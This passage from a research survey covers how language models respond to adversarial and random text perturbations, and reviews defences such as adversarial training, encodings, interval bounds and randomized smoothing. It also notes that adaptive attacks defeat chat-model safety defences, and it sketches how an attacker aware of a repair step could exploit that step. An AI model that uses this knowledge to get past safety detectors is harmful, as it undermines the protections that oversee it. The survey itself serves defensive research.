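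But CKA compares tokens by position, and a typo that splits a word shifts everything after it. CKA may then compare the hundredth token of the clean passage with a token from a different word in the edited one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this shift affects the results for every edit except random tokens and shuffling, which keep the token count the same. The low values for typos therefore don't establish a large change in the model's understanding of the passage.

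The researchers also intervened in the smallest GPT-2 with a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on the edited text, replaced one attention head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{edited}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $O$ is either of the two output measures. If the log-likelihood is 4 on clean text, 8 on edited text and 7 after patching, the recovery is 25%. The method needs matching positions, so they used it only for random tokens and shuffling.

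Recovery tended to be higher for heads with a high copying score, which measures how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to. Over the 144 heads, the rank correlation for log-likelihood was 0.76 with random tokens and 0.64 with shuffling. Adjusting for each head's layer and overall strength lowered these correlations only to 0.73 and 0.51.

Patching shows that restoring a particular head reduces the damage, but not that copying is the reason, because heads that copy may also differ from the others in other ways. Chan and colleagues claim only an association. Testing the cause would require changing a head's copying while leaving its other functions alone.

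In their last comparison, they picked positions at random, used HotFlip to choose the replacement tokens, and made a control with random tokens in the same positions. At a 30% rate, the smallest GPT-2's log-likelihood was 11.03 under the attack and 8.52 in the control, which is unsurprising because the attack maximizes this measure. Output divergence is more informative because the attack doesn't optimize for it, and it was also higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.57 in the control. Both measures were higher under the attack in all six models, so the choice of replacement tokens matters even when the number and position of the edits are the same.

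### Which part of a summary changes

Edited input can also leave most of a long answer intact and change only one important detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, argue that comparing whole outputs hides such errors. Their method splits the summaries of a clean and an edited article into segments at punctuation marks, matches the segments by meaning, and gives each clean segment $u$ a drift $d_u$. The training penalty is

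$$\bar d + \frac{\log\big(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_U}\big)}{\beta},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average drift of the $U$ segments. Suppose that one of ten segments has a drift of 0.8 and the others have none. The average is only 0.08, but with $\beta = 10$ the second term is 0.80, so training concentrates on the segment that changed.

Li and colleagues applied this penalty to BART, T5 and Mistral-7B while fine-tuning them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They also penalized large LoRA updates because they theorized that these amplify shifts in attention when the input changes. They define a measure of these shifts but don't report any values for it, and they leave testing the two penalties separately to future work. The experiments therefore compare training methods and don't establish where a summary goes wrong or whether attention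 is the cause.

The results are also mixed. For BART on news articles, Li and colleagues report that edits changed the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, by an average of 0.12%, 81% less than with the SMART training method. But their figures for the three kinds of edit, 0.06%, 0.15% and 0.57%, average 0.26%, which would be a reduction of about 60%. By their measure of meaning, the summaries changed slightly more than with SMART. For T5 on biomedical articles, typos changed the ROUGE-L score by 32%, which is hard to reconcile with a word-level edit rate of only 8% between the summaries.

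### From small models to large ones

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed and in how large the models were.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they only observed | Largest model with a stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altıntaş and colleagues | Tokenizer, before training | – | 7B, with one tokenizer |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Noise, token boundaries, prompt | Attention and internal similarity | 235B for accuracy, 30B for internal similarity |
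| Tsuji and colleagues | Neurons and heads, by switching them off | Location of typo neurons | 32B |
| Chan and colleagues | Head outputs, in the smallest GPT-2 | Internal similarity and attention | 1.5B |
| Li and colleagues | Training objective | – | 7B |

Larger models are more robust to misspellings. With one typo in the definition, Gemma 2's accuracy was 86% at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion. Altıntaş and colleagues found less benefit from size over a wider range of edits. They trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, and the average performance loss was 26%, 26% and 22%. The findings are compatible because greater size in the second experiment helped mainly with typos and similar noise, and little with other changes, such as unusual scripts and formatting.

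There is much less evidence about how model size affects the internal mechanisms. Chan and colleagues confirmed that HotFlip does more damage than random tokens in all six of their models, but they studied attention heads only in the smallest GPT-2. Only the companies that run the leading commercial models can patch those models' attention heads or switch off their neurons. The losses Romanou and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 may have the same causes as those in small open models, but these experiments can't confirm it.

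## Defences and mathematical guarantees

Some defences only make errors rarer, and researchers test them by attacking the defended model. A defence that does well against today's attacks may still fail against a better one. Other defences come with a proof that certain edits can't change the model's answer. The proof holds against every attacker who keeps to those edits, even one who knows exactly how the defence works.

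### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. *FreeLB* (2019) applies it to word embeddings instead of words. For a text with embeddings $e$ and correct label $y$, training of this kind looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(e + \delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

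The inner maximization takes a few gradient steps to find a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that point. FreeLB also uses the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps, so the model trains on several perturbations of each text with no more computation than ordinary multi-step adversarial training. With three inner steps, each update needs about three forward and backward passes instead of one.

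Adversarial training on shifted embeddings does not necessarily protect a model against word swaps. If the limit on the shift, $\epsilon$, is 0.1 and the nearest synonym is at a distance of 1, training never gets near the synonym. A much larger $\epsilon$ would reach it, but would also include unrelated words and many points that correspond to no word at all. A typo that splits a word into pieces adds tokens, which no shift of the existing embeddings can reproduce. And because the search for the worst shift uses gradients, it may miss that shift even within $\epsilon$.

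*FreeLB*'s method improved scores on standard benchmarks. The paper is explicitly about accuracy on ordinary text rather than security, so the method's modest results on AdvGLUE and in SemAttack's transfer test are unsurprising.

One could train on real word swaps instead, but that requires a discrete search at every training step. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rejected this as too slow. They noted that HotFlip's developers had trained a model on a fast version of their attack, but a search using more computation still fooled it.

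### One code for a word and its typos

*Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a defence that removes the edit before the classifier receives the text. A fixed function $\alpha$ converts the text $x$ into codes, and a classifier $g$ learns to predict labels from the codes, so the system's answer is $g(\alpha(x))$. If "foolish", "folish" and "fooilsh" all have the same code, swapping one for another can't change the answer because the classifier's input stays the same.

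Some typos get a different code from the original word. The method still works if a text has few possible encodings, because a program can then run the classifier $g$ on all of them. If three words in a review each have two possible codes, there are $2^3 = 8$ encodings to check, regardless of how many misspellings map to those codes. This gives the exact robust accuracy for the listed typos, and $g$ can be any kind of model.

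The classifier can no longer distinguish the merged words. With typos, it might treat "friend" and "fiend" alike. The problem is far worse with synonyms. Jia and colleagues tried putting two words in the same group whenever a chain of neighbours connected them. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 landed in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Most of the remaining words had no neighbours, so grouping them would achieve nothing.

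A typo encoding also doesn't protect against synonym attacks, because "foolish" and "silly" keep separate codes. An attacker who mixes kinds of edit, as SemAttack's combined function does, can therefore get around the encoding even though its guarantee for typos still holds.

### Proving that no allowed edit works

Let $S(x_i)$ be the candidate set for word $x_i$, including the word itself, and let $B(x)$ contain every text that results from choosing one candidate for each word. A guarantee for a text $x$ with correct label $y$ is a proof that

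$$\arg\max f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x).$$

With Jia and colleagues' candidate sets, a typical IMDB review has about $10^{31}$ versions, and the review with the most has $10^{271}$. A proof of robustness for a review has to cover all its versions without running the model on each.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the model is right and the proof of robustness succeeds. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy over all the allowed edits, because a model may be robust on a text even if the proof fails. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

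### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every number inside the model:

1. For each word, take the embeddings of all its candidates and record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every candidate.
2. At each layer, use the ranges of the inputs to calculate ranges for the outputs. For a weighted sum, the largest possible output combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. For a product of two inputs, it is enough to check the four combinations of their limits.
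3. At the end, compare the ranges of the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct label is above the highest possible logit for every other label, no combination of candidates can change the answer.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose a classifier embeds "good" as $(1.0, 0.8)$ and its only substitute, "fine", as $(0.5, 0.3)$. Its score is the first number minus the second, and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Both words score 0.2, so the swap is harmless. But the box containing both embeddings runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.8 in the second. The proof fails because the lowest score in the box is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, even though no word lies at that corner.

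To narrow the ranges, Jia and colleagues trained the model to minimize a mix of its ordinary loss and the upper limit on that loss under any allowed edit. They also added a trainable layer that rearranges the embeddings so that a box fits each candidate set more closely. Certified accuracy on IMDB never exceeded 52.2% unless this layer was applied before the boxes were drawn.

The table compares training methods for a small convolutional network on IMDB and a model that sums word vectors on SNLI. The attack is a genetic search, and data augmentation means adding four randomly edited copies of each training text. All figures are percentages.

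| Training | IMDB, accuracy under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, accuracy under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The true robust accuracy of the model trained with interval bounds on IMDB lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.8 percentage points. For the model trained with data augmentation on SNLI, the range is 7.7% to 68.5%.

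Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. It also took two to four times as long. But certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

Interval bounds don't extend well to large models, because each layer can widen the ranges it receives. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) does not report certified accuracy for BERT under this method, explaining that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses the same kind of bound for both character swaps and synonyms.

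### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which avoids analysing the model's layers. It makes many versions of a text by replacing every word at random, classifies each version, and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, so the model can be of any kind, including BERT.

The proof relies on the overlap between random versions of the original text and those of the attacked text. The defence draws random replacements for each word $x_i$ from a noise set $P_{x_i}$. Suppose the attacker swaps "foolish" for "silly", and the two words have noise sets of ten words each, nine of them in common. Then 90% of the random draws for "foolish" are words equally likely to be drawn for "silly", so the swap can move at most 10% of the votes.

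Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the noise set of word $i$ and that of any synonym the attacker may use. If the attacker can replace every word, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

In the worst case, the correct label loses this share, $q_X$, and its closest rival gains it, so the answer is safe if the correct label's lead is greater than $2q_X$.

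Take the review "a foolish film", with overlaps of 0.9 for "foolish" and 0.95 for "film", and no synonyms for "a". Then $q_X = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.145$. Suppose the classifier labels 4,000 of 5,000 random versions negative and the other 1,000 positive.

| Step | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of the vote | 80% | 20% |
| Largest shift an attacker could cause | −14.5 | +14.5 |
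| Worst case | 65.5% | 34.5% |

Negative still wins by 31 points. The observed shares are only estimates, however, so Ye and colleagues subtract a sampling allowance that limits the risk of wrongly certifying a text to 1%. For two labels and $n = 5{,}000$ draws, it is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100 + \ln 2}{2n}} \approx 0.046.$$

This leaves a lead of about 26 points, so no allowed combination of synonyms can change the answer. If the vote were 62% to 38%, the lead of 24 points would be less than the possible shift of 29, and the proof would fail even if no harmful edit existed. At 66% to 34%, the lead would exceed the shift by 3 points, which is less than the sampling allowance, but about 12,000 draws with the same result would be enough to certify the text.

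Even a 99% overlap for each of the 215 words in an average IMDB review would let the attacker shift up to 88% of the vote. Ye and colleagues limit this influence by building the noise sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain connects 100 words or fewer, they all share one noise set, so their overlap is 100% and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. Only words in longer chains, whose noise sets contain just the nearest 100 words, give the attacker any influence.

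For a convolutional network on IMDB, raising the limit above 100 increases the overlap but makes the random texts less like the original.

| Maximum size of noise set | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

Certified accuracy reached 87.35% with BERT. An undefended BERT got 91% of the clean reviews right but only 20.1% after TextFooler had edited them. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so smoothing lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by at most about four points. It also required 5,000 runs of the model per review. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, certified accuracy for the convolutional network was only 24.9%, though still well above the 14.0% that Ye and colleagues obtained with interval bounds.

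*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a much larger fall in clean accuracy under SAFER, from 96% to 82%, and attributes it to noise sets that connect unrelated words. Certified accuracies are no easier to compare across papers than attack success rates. The causal intervention method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, which its paper presents as about 7 points better than any rival, but *SAFER* reports 87.35%, so the experiments must have differed in more than the defence. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' rerun of the interval method on IMDB gave 79.7%, compared with 74.2% in the original paper, which used different synonym lists.

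### What the proof takes for granted

Both methods let the attacker change every word at once, but only to listed synonyms, so the proof doesn't cover a typo, an added sentence or a synonym missing from the list. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. Ye and colleagues suggest adding the "unknown word" token to every synonym list as a crude way to cover unlisted words.

The proof also assumes that no listed substitution changes the correct answer. If "ham" is listed as a substitute for "pie", a model with a guarantee must give the same answer for both, so the certificate would guarantee an error in an inference pair where the swap changes whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A shorter list reduces this risk but also makes the proof easier, so high certified accuracy may partly reflect a short list.

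### Guarantees when any token may change

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) let the attacker replace a limited number of tokens with any other tokens, not just synonyms from a list. They certified detectors that label a request as harmful or harmless, which they built by giving a language model a suitable system prompt.

In one version of the defence, each token has a probability $\beta$ of being masked, and the detector classifies many masked copies. If the attacker changes $d$ tokens, a masked copy of the new text can match one of the old text only when the mask hides all $d$ changes, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. The proof assumes the worst about all the other copies. If the detector flags a share $p$ of the masked copies of the original, it must still flag at least

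$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the masked copies of the altered request. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two changed tokens, $\beta^d$ is 1%. A detector that flags 99.5% of the original's copies is then sure to flag at least 0.5% of the altered text's copies. With three changed tokens the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on such a bound knowing only the share $p$, as Ye and colleagues had done for synonyms.

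A guarantee of 0.5% is useful only if the defence raises an alarm at very low shares, and Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%. At that threshold, the GPT-4o detector withstood an average of 2.00 changed tokens with masking and 2.02 when random tokens replaced the masks. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.82 and 1.54.

The threshold largely determines these numbers. With masking at $\beta = 0.1$, no detector could be certified for more than four changed tokens, because $0.1^5$ is below the 0.0046% threshold. At a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average number of changes certified fell to zero. A low threshold could also mean more false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using harmless prompts, but they caution that this doesn't independently measure how often the detector would flag harmless requests in general. The method requires a lot of computation, at a million samples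 per request. With 10,000 samples, the average for masking in a smaller test fell from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

Without a synonym list, a guarantee covering more than about two tokens would soon stop making sense, because the edits could remove the request's harmful meaning. By the researchers' annotation, an average of only 2.12 tokens in these short requests could change before that became possible. SAFER lets the attacker change every word but restricts the replacements to a list, while this guarantee allows any replacement in about two places. Neither proof covers inserted or deleted words.

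How well a defence without a proof performs can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. Chen and colleagues found that most non-random defences of chat models' safety refusals did well against attackers who did not know about them, but failed almost completely when the attack targeted the whole defended system. A good score for a randomized defence is also weak evidence of robustness, because randomness can prevent an attack from finding errors that are still there.

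### Asking the model to repair its instruction

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues at Imperial College London tested several defences that come without proofs. As in PromptRobust, they edited the instruction and left the data unchanged. They used Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-large, with six instructions for each of three datasets: SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical.

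In self-denoising, the model must use some worked examples to restore the damaged instruction before starting the task. An iterative version repeats the restoration until the instruction stops changing, up to five times. Another version first fine-tunes the model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts. The table gives performance drop rates in percent.

| Defence | TextFooler (words) | DeepWordBug (characters) |
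|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 7.7 |
| Replace improbable words | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Train the model to represent damaged and clean instructions alike | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Self-denoising | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| Iterative self-denoising | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 7.2 | 3.0 |

Simple self-denoising recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to character edits but only a quarter of that lost to word swaps. The intended word is usually clear from a misspelling, but it is harder to spot a swap when the wrong word is a real one that may look intentional. Fine-tuning helped with word swaps, but the training pairs came partly from the same collection as the test instructions, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with that collection's style of edits.

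The main text of the paper doesn't specify whether the search for damaging edits ran against the defended models. If it ran against the undefended ones, the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the repair step. An attacker who knew about it could look for instructions that the model "repairs" into something wrong, or that seem to need no repair, such as PromptRobust's "calculate the address to the following problem".

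Agrawal and colleagues report that self-denoising has a negligible effect on accuracy when instructions are clean. It also takes little compute when many texts share an instruction, because the model repairs the instruction only once. Voting over several instructions takes more compute, since the model processes every text with each of them.

### Removing the average shift

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) show that random edits can shift a model's scores in a consistent direction as well as scatter them around their original values. Suppose a positive review has a score of 0.5, any score above zero means "positive", and typos lower the score by an average of 0.8. The average score is then −0.3, so most misspelled versions count as negative, even if their scores differ little from one another.

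Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy they call debiasing, which estimates the average shift and subtracts it. Here that means adding 0.8 to every score. But a clean negative review with a score of −0.5 would then score 0.3 and count as positive. The more flexible version therefore uses linear regression to predict the shift for each input from the model's internal features. It needs clean texts and edited copies, but no correct labels.

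Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on how far random edits move a score. If $C$ is the largest average shift over $m$ texts and $V$ the largest variance, then with probability at least $1 - \phi$ the movement stays below

$$C + \sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\phi}}.$$

Reducing the scatter $V$ can't bring this limit below $C$, which is the argument for removing the shift directly. The limit is very conservative, since its second term is 37 standard deviations when $m = 70$ and $\phi = 0.05$, values used in the experiments.

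The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B on classification tasks where the edits lowered accuracy by more than 1%. Format edits changed the prompt's template, while text edits added typos, invisible or look-alike characters and markup. The table shows average results for the regression version. Accuracy is balanced, so every label counts equally.

| Model and edits | Accuracy lost to edits | Share of the loss recovered | Change in clean accuracy |
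|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

Most of these recoveries are far larger than the 15% that chain of thought achieved for Claude Opus 4.5 under random edits, though the models and tests differ. Debiasing raises overall accuracy only if enough prompts contain such edits. For Llama with text edits, the averages imply a gain of about 14% on edited prompts and a loss of 16% on clean ones, so more than half of the prompts would have to be edited. For Qwen with format edits, about 15% of prompts would be enough.

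Debiasing adds almost no overhead to running the model, but it requires access to the model's internals. Early tests on tasks with written answers suggest that its effect depends on which layer is corrected. Text edits lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 34 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of that loss, while one at layer 32 made the loss considerably worse.

The certificates in this study are weaker than those of Jia or Ye and their colleagues. They guarantee that at least 90% of random edits leave the answer correct, given the assumed distribution of edits. Under the less restrictive of two statistical tests, debiasing raised the share of certified texts from 9% to 56% for Qwen with format edits, and from 21% to 30% for Llama with text edits. The models classified edited versions of certified texts almost perfectly.

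Zhou and colleagues state that their edits are random and not adversarial, so they did not test the defence against any attacker. The certificate would not stop an attacker either. If 10% of the edits to a text may still cause an error, an attacker trying random edits would need about ten attempts on average to find one that does.
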